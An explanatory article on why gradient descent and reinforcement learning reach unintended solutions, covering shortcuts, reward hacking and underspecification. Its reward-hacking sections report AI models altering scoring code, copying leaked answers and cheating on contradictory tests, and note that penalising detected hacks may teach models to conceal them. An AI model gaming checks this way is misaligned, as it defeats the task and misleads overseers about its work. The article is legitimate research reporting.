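# How Stochastic Gradient Descent Finds Solutions Its Designers Did Not Intend

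## How stochastic gradient descent searches for a solution

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the procedure that trains almost all modern neural networks, including image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These start at random values, so the network's outputs are useless at first. SGD then changes the weights slightly, thousands or millions of times, to make the outputs score better on a measure the designers chose.

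The designers choose the form of the network, the training data and the measure, but SGD sets the parameters. Usually a great many parameter settings score equally well, and each is a solution, even if the resulting network uses a method or pursues a goal that nobody had in mind. For instance, an image classifier might recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Researchers disagree about why training ends at such unintended solutions, and the disagreement is largely about what SGD does at each step.

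### The update rule

In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, Ajeya Cotra describes machine learning as searching over possible programs rather than writing one. For a neural network, the candidate programs are all the possible settings of its parameters. These settings make up parameter space, which has one dimension for each parameter, so each point is a complete network.

The loss, L(w), measures how badly the network with parameters w does on its training data. Where the output is a single number, half the squared difference between output and target is a common choice. The gradient, ∇L(w), is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little and the others stayed put. A small move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

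w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole data set at every step would take too long, so SGD estimates it from a small batch of examples, drawn at random for each step (hence "stochastic"). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained small image classifiers with an initial step size of 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the network, and cut it by 5% after each pass through the data.

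SGD searches locally, making small changes to the current weights. A cruder local search would try some random small changes, test each one and keep the best. As Cotra points out, with billions of parameters it is impractical to sample enough changes, whereas the gradient gives a good direction in one calculation. But the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights. SGD moves downhill from its starting point without comparing alternative solutions, and once the slope is zero, the gradient no longer moves it. The designers' intentions affect the update only through the loss on the batch, and two networks with the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, however differently they compute those outputs.

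All this supposes a fixed data set with the right answers in it. Reinforcement learning has no such data set. The model, here called the policy, makes complete attempts at a task (rollouts), and an automated grader gives each one a reward. In chess, say, the training data come from the games that the policy itself plays. The simplest update is

w ← w + η(R − b)∇log π(rollout)

where π(rollout) is the probability that the policy produces that rollout, R is its reward and b is the average reward. The sign is now a plus because the aim is to raise a score. The gradient in this formula points towards making the rollout more probable, and the reward only sets how far to go, or whether to go the other way.

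In reinforcement learning, training can directly reinforce only behaviour that the policy has sampled. A strategy that never occurs contributes nothing to the update, however well it would have scored, though its probability may drift as a side effect of other changes. If a policy tries a strategy once in 10,000 rollouts on average and training draws 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that the strategy never turns up. Labelled data, by contrast, supplies the right answer even when the network had given it almost no probability. When a sampled strategy turns up early and scores well, it becomes more frequent, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the alignment research group Geodesic, illustrates such "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a toy model where the outcome depends on the policy's starting state.

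### An example with two weights

The smallest case in which SGD goes wrong needs two weights and one training example. Let the network's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The designers want it to depend on the first feature, x₁, which might measure the shape of an animal in a picture. The second feature, x₂, might measure the colour of the background. It has nothing to do with the task but happens to accompany x₁ in the training data, and its values are ten times as large. The single training example is x = (1, 10), with target 1, so the loss is

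L(w) = ½(w₁ + 10w₂ − 1)²

Every setting with w₁ + 10w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, and these settings form a straight line in the plane of the two weights. The line includes the intended solution, (1, 0), but also (0, 0.1), which ignores the animal, and odd solutions like (11, −1).

If e is the error, w₁ + 10w₂ − 1, the gradient is (e, 10e). Every step moves the second weight ten times as far as the first because its feature is ten times as large. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.001. The error is −1 and the gradient is (−1, −10), so the first update changes the weights to (0.001, 0.01). The output on the training example is now 0.101, and the error is −0.899. Each further step multiplies the error by 0.899 again.

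| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Output on (1, 10) | Output on (1, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.101 | −0.099 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0649 | 0.655 | −0.642 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0990 | 1.000 | −0.980 |

Since w₂ stays at ten times w₁ throughout, the end point must satisfy w₁ + 100w₁ = 1, which gives (1/101, 10/101). On the training example, the first feature contributes 1/101 of the output and the second contributes 100/101, so 99% of the correct answer comes from the accidental cue. On the input (1, −10), where the two cues have opposite signs, the intended solution outputs 1 and the trained network outputs −0.98. The table also shows that the network's output on this input moves steadily further from 1 as the training loss falls.

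If training starts at (1, 0) instead, the error and gradient are both zero, so the weights never move. The same is true for a start at (0, 0.1) or (11, −1). From (0.5, 0), gradient descent ends near (0.505, 0.050), where each cue supplies about half of the output. In all these cases, gradient descent ends at the point on the line of perfect fits nearest to its start, because every update adds a multiple of (1, 10) to the weights and that direction is perpendicular to the line. From (0, 0), that point is about 0.1 away, compared with 1 for the intended solution.

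Zhang and colleagues give the argument for linear models of any size. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the targets, and it has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of any perfect fit. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) shows that most common variants of SGD reach the same solution, though Adam and similar rules can reach a different one.

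A small norm does not guarantee a good solution. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model of this kind to images of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step cut the error on new images from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. In the two-weight example, the norm depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the designers divide the second feature by 100 before training, the input becomes (1, 0.1), and the model that gradient descent finds from zero weights now gets 99% of its output from the intended cue. Networks with several layers are not linear, and the nearest-point rule does not apply to them unchanged. But their loss also allows more than one solution, so something other than the loss must determine which one training finds.

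### The size of parameter space

In *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, a review of the theory, E, Ma and colleagues (2020) report that when a network has more parameters (m) than training examples (n), the parameter settings with zero training error form a surface of dimension m − n. With two weights and one example, this surface is the line above. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, each with a single number as its target, it has 950,000 dimensions.

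Some of the different weight settings that stochastic gradient descent can reach compute the same function. A hidden layer is a row of units between input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 512 units can be ordered in 512! ways, or about 10^1166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the number for three such layers as 10^3498, while the observable universe has about 10^82 atoms. Only the seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, determines which of these copies a run reaches.

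Many networks also allow continuous parameter changes that leave the function unchanged. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not affect the function. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that reordering and rescaling are the only sufficiently regular transformations of the whole parameter space that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. Each hidden unit contributes one dimension of rescaling.

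Rescaling removes only a tiny fraction of the dimensions. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained took in images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, had a single hidden layer of 512 units and sorted the images into ten classes. It had 1,209,866 parameters. Rescaling removes 512 dimensions, which leaves 1,209,354 for a training set of 50,000 images. So the symmetries produce a huge number of copies of each network, but there is still an enormous variety of networks that compute different things.

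SGD may reach only a small part of that variety. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two image classifiers in separate runs and reordered the hidden units of one so that the loss did not rise anywhere on the straight line between the two networks' weights. This suggests that runs from different seeds can be much more alike than their raw weights are. But they also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering can connect in this way.

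In 2016, Zhang and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that the space of possible solutions contains useless ones as well as good ones. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and left the training settings unchanged. The network could then only memorise 50,000 arbitrary pairings of image and label. A 512-unit network learned to reproduce 99.34% of the random labels but scored 10.61% on new images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network fitted all of its training images and scored 50.51% on new ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Memorising random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones.

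The result was a shock at the time because the standard theory explained success on new data by limits on what a type of model could fit, and these networks seemed to have hardly any. The result also implies that a network with enough parameters can fit the true labels on its training images and random labels on other images. This unintended solution has a perfect training score but is useless on the other images. Ordinary training on true labels evidently does not end there, although nothing in the loss rules it out.

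Researchers still dispute why models that fit their training data perfectly can also predict new data well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that such models make different predictions about unseen cases, so the learning algorithm has to choose among them. Many researchers hold that it favours simple models. The paper objects that this explanation assumes a link between an individual model's simplicity and its success on new data, which no theorem establishes.

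### Three kinds of unintended solution

Memorised noise is useless to everyone. The solutions that worry designers are more often competent ones, and they go wrong in different ways.

Some solutions exploit a loophole in the objective. Suppose a model earns a reward for each test that its program passes. It can earn full reward by writing code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The model then scores highly without doing the task, even during training, because the score is a poor measure of the task. In reinforcement learning, this is called reward hacking. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI list it, along with deception, as a way such training can introduce unexpected misalignment. More rollouts under the same grader do not help, because every successful exploit earns full reward.

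A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data and fails elsewhere. The two-weight network has learned one. Its objective is correct, because 1 is the right answer for (1, 10) and the loss penalises any other. But the training data lacks a second example, (1, −10) with target 1, which would leave the weights (1, 0) as the only perfect fit. Wilson and colleagues constructed a larger problem of this type, in which every training example has some features that occur in no other example. These features identify the label during training but are useless on new data, where the only feature that still works is one that always equals the label.

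A network can also give correct answers, in training and out of distribution, by a method nobody foresaw. This is much of the appeal of deep learning, which, as Cotra notes, does not require the programmer to know much about how the final solution will look. Someone who plays noughts and crosses badly can still set up a search for a winning strategy. But an unforeseen method that works and a shortcut may look the same on the training data. To tell them apart, designers have to test the network under new conditions or work out what it computes.

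The boundaries between these categories are unclear. In the programming case, code that recognises the tests exploits a loophole if the tests are the objective, but is a shortcut if they are a sample of the inputs the program ought to handle. The better description depends on what the designers meant the tests to be, which they may never have decided.

### Five explanations

There are five competing explanations for unintended solutions, some of which can be true together. The first is that the designers wrote down a loss or reward that unintended behaviour satisfies as well as intended behaviour does, or better. The second is that the training data fit other rules as well as the intended one. The third is that some functions take up a far larger share of parameter space than others, and training tends to end at those. The fourth is that the solution depends on the path the optimizer takes,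 and so on the starting point, the order of the data and the relative speed at which different weights grow. The fifth concerns reinforcement learning, where whatever traits go along with high reward become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to describe this process quantitatively.

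## The view that faulty objectives cause unintended solutions

The simplest explanation is that the objective was faulty. In its strongest form, this view holds that the optimizer worked correctly and that an unintended solution scored better on the written objective than the intended one. If so, a stronger optimizer would have made the unintended outcome more likely, and only changing the objective could have prevented it.

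### A boat race with the wrong optimum

Suppose a racing game gives points for hitting targets along a course. A boat that races to the finish earns 180 points in 60 seconds, and finishing ends the episode. Near the start, some targets reappear shortly after the boat hits them, so a boat that circles among them earns 3 points a second until time runs out. The designers want the boat to finish, but circling earns more whenever the time limit is longer than 60 seconds. With a limit of 300 seconds, circling earns 900 points.

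A bonus for finishing does not by itself stop the boat from circling. If the bonus is 1,000 points, the best policy in a 300-second episode is to circle for 240 seconds and then race to the finish, which earns 720 + 180 + 1,000 = 1,900 points. A boat that races at once earns only 1,180. If the designers replace the bonus with a deduction of 4 points per second, circling loses a point a second, but finishing scores 180 − 240 = −60. If a crash also ends the episode, a boat that crashes after 5 seconds without hitting a target scores −20, more than a boat that finishes. Using the bonus and the deduction together makes racing at once the best of these strategies, with 940 points.

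DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in a real game of this kind as reward shaping, meaning small rewards along the way that make a goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based version, the designers assign a number to every position, such as its distance along the course, and the boat's reward at each step is the change in that number. The changes add up to zero over a full circle, so the boat gets no net reward for circling.

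### When a proxy can be hacked

The reward that designers write down is a proxy for the true reward, which measures what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when optimizing a proxy is safe. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

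J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same amount, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the set in the same order.

The main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, where each step's reward depends only on that step. If the set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards are equivalent on it. If a policy is in an open set, so are all policies with slightly different action probabilities. The set of all policies that may act at random contains an open set. The set of policies whose reward is within some margin of the best also contains one, so the theorem still applies when poor policies are ruled out.

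Allowing policies to choose actions at random can make a proxy reward rank them in the wrong order. In a one-step example, a boat can race, circle or stay still. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. If the boat must choose one action with certainty, the proxy never reverses the true order, though it scores racing and circling equally. But a policy that races 60% of the time and otherwise stays still earns more true reward on average than one that always circles (1.2 against 1) and less proxy reward (0.6 against 1).

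The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, meaning how often, on average, it takes each action in each state (later visits may count for less). A policy's total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The points with the same true reward as a given policy therefore lie on a flat surface through it, and the points with the same proxy reward also lie on a flat surface through it. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, leaving a wedge where the proxy reward is higher than the given policy's and the true reward is lower. An open set of policies fills a small region around the point, so some of those policies lie in the wedge, however thin it is. Unhackable rewards must therefore share the same surface and increase on the same side of it. Because total reward is linear in the visit counts, they then rank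 all policies the same way.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial proxy can only rank them as the true reward does or reverse that ranking.

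The theorem does not transfer directly to large language models. A model has far fewer parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so the policies it can express form a thin slice of all possible policies and contain no open set. On infinite sets like this, unhackable proxies sometimes exist. Skalse and colleagues warn that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never come near either policy, and they concede that this may be too strict. For example, solving climate change would earn a dishwashing robot low proxy reward and high true reward, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do it.

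*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. This definition is closer to what engineers complain about. It also means that whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the choice of base policy.

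### Two early cases

The invented race is a simplified version of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used to test reinforcement learning. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that the company used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets and does not directly reward progress around the course. The policy learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

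Ordinary training on a loss can find loopholes too. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs to learn from. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two further networks judge whether the results look real. The objective also requires a round trip to return the original image, so for photographs x and maps y it includes the loss

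‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The designers hoped F would preserve the meaning of the photograph. But an ordinary map omits details such as the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so G could not restore the original photograph from it. F learned to hide the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, which G learned to read.

The researchers noticed that black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed solid grey there. Boosting the map's contrast made the hidden pattern visible. When they added noise with an amplitude of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it could. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

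### Rates of reward hacking in recent models

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem before they answer. They learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning, and many of their training tasks use automatic tests, which can have loopholes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes altered scoring code or retrieved answers that the grader had already computed. Such hacking occurred in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mainly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one of them. METR found these cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model flag runs for human review. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be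 higher.

METR suggests that the model hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. It contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners policy, which had no concept of a race. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time. In another test, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the task as research with real-world consequences. Because the model earns no reward in such evaluations, METR treats the hacking as behaviour learned in training.

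Deciding what counts as hacking is often difficult. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating. On tasks that required repairing real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected value and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. These tasks could not be passed honestly, so ordinary tasks should produce less cheating.

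In 2026 the problem became serious enough to interfere with measurement. METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR's progress report of June 2026 found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours.

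At the data company Scale AI, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed five benchmarks. They counted a run as hacking only if they found evidence of a specific exploit, of intent and of relevance to the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks:

| Model | Developer | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with confirmed hacking |
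|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

Most of the later fall came because fewer runs copied a reference solution left in the project's stored history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute this to better alignment, because access to that history and to the internet may have differed between runs. The change in which tasks the models passed explains only a little of the fall for Anthropic's models, since Fable 5 had hacked 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Another reason for caution about the zero is that OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

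Reward hacking also occurs when an honest solution is available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of the solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with data sets of 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000 rows. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points.

### Loopholes found during training

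Some developers have described exploits that arose during training, as well as those found by testing finished models. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained agents on a mixture of tasks, including programming tasks whose solutions had leaked into the working environment. In one early run, agents used a leaked solution in 12.33% of all attempts at these tasks but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, and training then made this copying more probable.

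*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching for information. Its reward gave separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format, all of which it could earn without finding the right answer. The average reward stayed at about 0.50 while exact matches with the right answer fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers first suspected the limit on the agent's output length, but the problem returned after they doubled it, and they concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause.

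Human preferences are harder to write down than test results, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate them. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (November 2026) describes how the AI company Reflection did this for its language model Beam. The reward model compared each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model on nine criteria, including correctness, focus and tone. It gave one of five grades, which became a reward between 0 and 1. A separate judge, calibrated against human preferences, compared Beam with other models and gave it an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the first training recipe, this rating peaked early and then collapsed as Beam exploited the reward model.

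Reflection switched to stronger judges and stronger comparison answers, and the rating then levelled off early instead of collapsing. Because the reward model preferred long answers, the company also subtracted a penalty for length. Two more graders reduced the reward for padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and for asking for clarification instead of answering. Every two weeks, people rated fresh answers from the latest versions, since old ratings could not reliably reveal new exploits. Under the final recipe, the rating rose throughout training. The judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with the rival model GLM-5.2, and it won 56.3% according to human raters.

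Reflection solved another problem with Beam by simplifying the reward. To teach it to admit ignorance, Reflection had ranked responses from best to worst as confident correct answers, hedged correct answers, abstentions, hedged errors and other errors. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. The new reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with hedged answers counting as abstentions. If the policy has a probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is p, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.5.

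### What a faulty objective does not explain

The cases support the claim that loopholes score well under the objective, but they offer less evidence about why training finds a particular one. In CycleGAN, the gradient explains this, because it passes from the round-trip loss through G to F and so indicates how each pixel of the map should change to help G restore the photograph. The CoastRunners policy had no such guidance and had to hit the reappearing targets by chance before training could reinforce circling. With the same reward function, a policy that learned early to follow the course might never have visited the lagoon. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not explain which loophole training finds, because it deliberately assumes nothing about the path that training takes.

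Under many graders, the maximum reward is the same for exploiting a loophole as for solving the task honestly. If a program earns 1 for passing every test, an honest program and a copied one both earn 1. Copying has an advantage only while the policy is bad at the task. If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time and copying always works, copying earns ten times as much on average, but this gap closes as the policy improves. Whether the policy learns to copy therefore depends on both the reward and how good it is at the task when it first tries copying.

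Comparisons between models suggest the same thing, though less clearly. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking on a set of competition mathematics problems, while on another task its detector flagged most runs. So a task does need to offer an opportunity to hack. Where there was one, GLM-5.2 hacked 1.6 times per run and Kimi K3 0.8 times, mostly by writing training data based on test questions. Two GPT models hacked 0.3 and 0.1 times per run, usually by repeating a method with different seeds and keeping the best score. A defender of the faulty-objective view can reply that the models behaved differently because their training rewards differed, and the comparison cannot rule that out.

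Instructions can also change how often a model cheats while the tests stay the same. On one set of impossible programming tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report faulty tests. METR had much less success with o3, which still cheated in most runs after being told not to. If a change of wording can nearly eliminate cheating, the reward had not made it the model's only response to a test it could not pass.

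### How far repairs have worked

On this view, designers should specify the task better, and some repairs have worked well. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, although it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on the tasks with contradictory tests, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The *Maco-RL* developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files from tampering.

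Closing one route to an answer may leave another open. Luo and colleagues repaired a software task by blocking the route a model had used to reach protected material, and replaying the old exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After they removed the copy, they ran another round of attempts, in which one passed honestly and none reached the material. In another task, three models had fetched an existing description of a robot from different places online, so the repair had to block internet access altogether. Only one fresh attempt then passed. The evidence comes from three case studies, including a simpler one, and shows only that the repairs worked for the models and number of attempts tested.

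Reward models have proved harder to repair. In 2016, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but a model trained on such feedback can have its own loopholes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collected the exploits that a policy had discovered and used them to train a new reward model. During training against the new model, its scores again kept rising while a separate measure of quality declined, and most of the exploits were new. Beam's final recipe did better, but it relied on repeated human checks rather than a single corrected reward.

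*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves the more limited guarantee that the best policy under its repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but a policy can earn more true reward than the reference policy and still exploit loopholes.

METR warns that punishing the hacks a monitor detects also rewards the hacks it misses, so a fall in detected cheating might only mean that the model has become better at hiding it. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring code, which removes the reward for an exploit even when the monitor would miss it. But even a flawless grader can score only the cases it receives, so a correct loss did not stop the two-weight network from learning to rely on the background.

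## The view that ambiguous training data cause unintended solutions

A second explanation is that the training data are ambiguous. Even when the objective scores every training example correctly, an intended rule and an unintended one may give the same answers on all of them. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which rule the model learns then depends on chance and on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one solution to another when both fit the data.

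Designers can tell such a case from a loophole by applying their objective to the situation in which the behaviour goes wrong. The boat that circles in the lagoon keeps earning points, which makes it a loophole. A classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach has a high loss on that picture, but its training data contained no such pictures.

### Why more data of the same kind may not help

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of such failures, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. The network could therefore fit the data by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when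 the stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

Designers normally test a network on randomly held-out examples. This exposes a network that has only memorised its training set, but it doesn't expose a shortcut like this one, because the held-out examples here follow the same pattern as the training set.

Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of the cases the designers sample from. The chance that n random examples include none of these cases is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, the chance is 37% for 1,000 examples and about 0.005% for 10,000. If ε is zero, the chance is 100% for any n. More data therefore helps only if the source contains cases where the shortcut fails, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large data sets keep systematic biases.

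Two versions of the same epidemic model can fit early case counts equally well but forecast very different epidemics. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fitted this model by gradient descent and got very different forecasts depending on the initial value of D. For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. Counts from nearer the peak would distinguish the two, as would a direct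 measurement of how long patients stay infectious, but more counts from the early weeks would barely help.

### A pneumonia classifier that relied on the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut in a medical task. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

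A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. The network probably achieved its high combined score by telling the two hospitals apart, since ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own.

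To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only how the cases were split between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
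| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals and the worse it did at Indiana. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the gap almost vanished. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the trend is the same whichever hospital had the higher rate.

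Ambiguity only partly explains this case. An X-ray does not always settle the diagnosis, so a network that used the hospital as well as the lungs would score higher on the training population than one that looked only at the lungs. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which the best predictor for the training data must use the misleading cue. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, so the hospital helped to predict how an X-ray was labelled as well as whether the patient had the disease.

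### Equally accurate networks that fail differently

D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases where the intended rule scores as well as any other. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. To detect this, they repeated the training with an arbitrary change, such as a new seed, and gave the resulting networks stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. The networks should all rely on a misleading cue to a similar extent if it raises the training score, but they could differ if rules without it score just as well.

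The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies were 75.9% accurate on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones. The researchers found similar differences among 100 versions of a language model that works out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but in a stress test, the correlation between a version's links between gender and profession and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

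These results show that ordinary accuracy leaves some behaviour undetermined, but the copies also had a lot in common. Their accuracy on pixelated images averaged 19.7%, a fall of 56 points that was far larger than the differences between them. Some of that fall is unavoidable because pixelation destroys information.

### An agent that ran past the coin

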